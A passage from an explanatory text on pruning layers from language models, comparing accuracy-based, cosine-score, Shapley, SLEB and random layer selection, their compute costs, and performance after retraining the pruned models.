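| 6 | 84.6 | 33.6 | 25.4 |
| 9 | 2,550 | 63.8 | 45.3 |
| 12 | 15,139 | 127 | 305 |

SLEB and the Shapley method both account for interactions between layers, and both did far better than ShortGPT after nine or more removals. But they also choose which layers to remove using loss or perplexity, which favours them in a test of perplexity. The Shapley method did worse than SLEB on WikiText-2 after 12 removals, though it did better on two other text collections.

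Recalculating measured accuracy takes longer than using the cosine score, by an amount that depends on the calibration set. In Hinostroza and colleagues' experiments, recalculating accuracy took between 1.06 hours on CodeAlpaca and 7.70 hours on C4, while the cosine score took 3.55 minutes and 9.54 minutes on those sets. Removing eight layers one at a time from a 32-layer model takes 228 ablations if every remaining layer is measured at each step. Ranking the layers once takes 32, which would reduce the average time from 4.6 hours to about 45 minutes, still well above the cosine score's 9 minutes.

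A method that wins a pruning comparison found a good set of layers to remove for those tests, but its score may not correctly measure what each layer does. Ranking layers by the measured drop from removing each one alone is by definition a perfect ranking of single-layer effects on the calibration questions, yet removing the lowest quarter at once gave results only slightly better than the cosine score. A score can therefore predict single-layer drops very well and still lead to a poor choice of layers to remove together. Conversely, if layers A and B do the same job, a good pruning method removes one and keeps the other, but nobody could infer from that choice that the two layers do the same job.

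### Retraining after pruning

Engineers often train a pruned model further to recover some of the lost performance, which they call healing. Hinostroza and colleagues trained their pruned models for up to ten passes through each test's training questions. The table gives average performance on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score. The figure for removing a random quarter of the layers was recalculated from the published accuracies.

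| Share of layers removed | By accuracy | By cosine score | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | 44.9 |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

When a quarter of the layers are removed and the model is retrained, the accuracy and cosine methods perform almost equally well. An engineer planning to do this could reasonably use the cosine score and save several hours of computation. Random removal is still about 15 points worse, so the choice of layers matters, although Hinostroza and colleagues describe performance at this level as nearly independent of the pruning method.

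With 50 per cent of the layers removed, ranking layers by accuracy gives a result 11 points higher than ranking them by cosine score. Much of the gap comes from MMLU, where the retrained models scored 55.5 per cent with the accuracy ranking and 26.1 per cent with the cosine ranking. Retraining hardly changed either model's MMLU accuracy, so it didn't make up for the poorer choice of layers on that test. Hinostroza and colleagues also used the test questions to choose the best of the ten training passes, which probably makes all the retrained results slightly too high.
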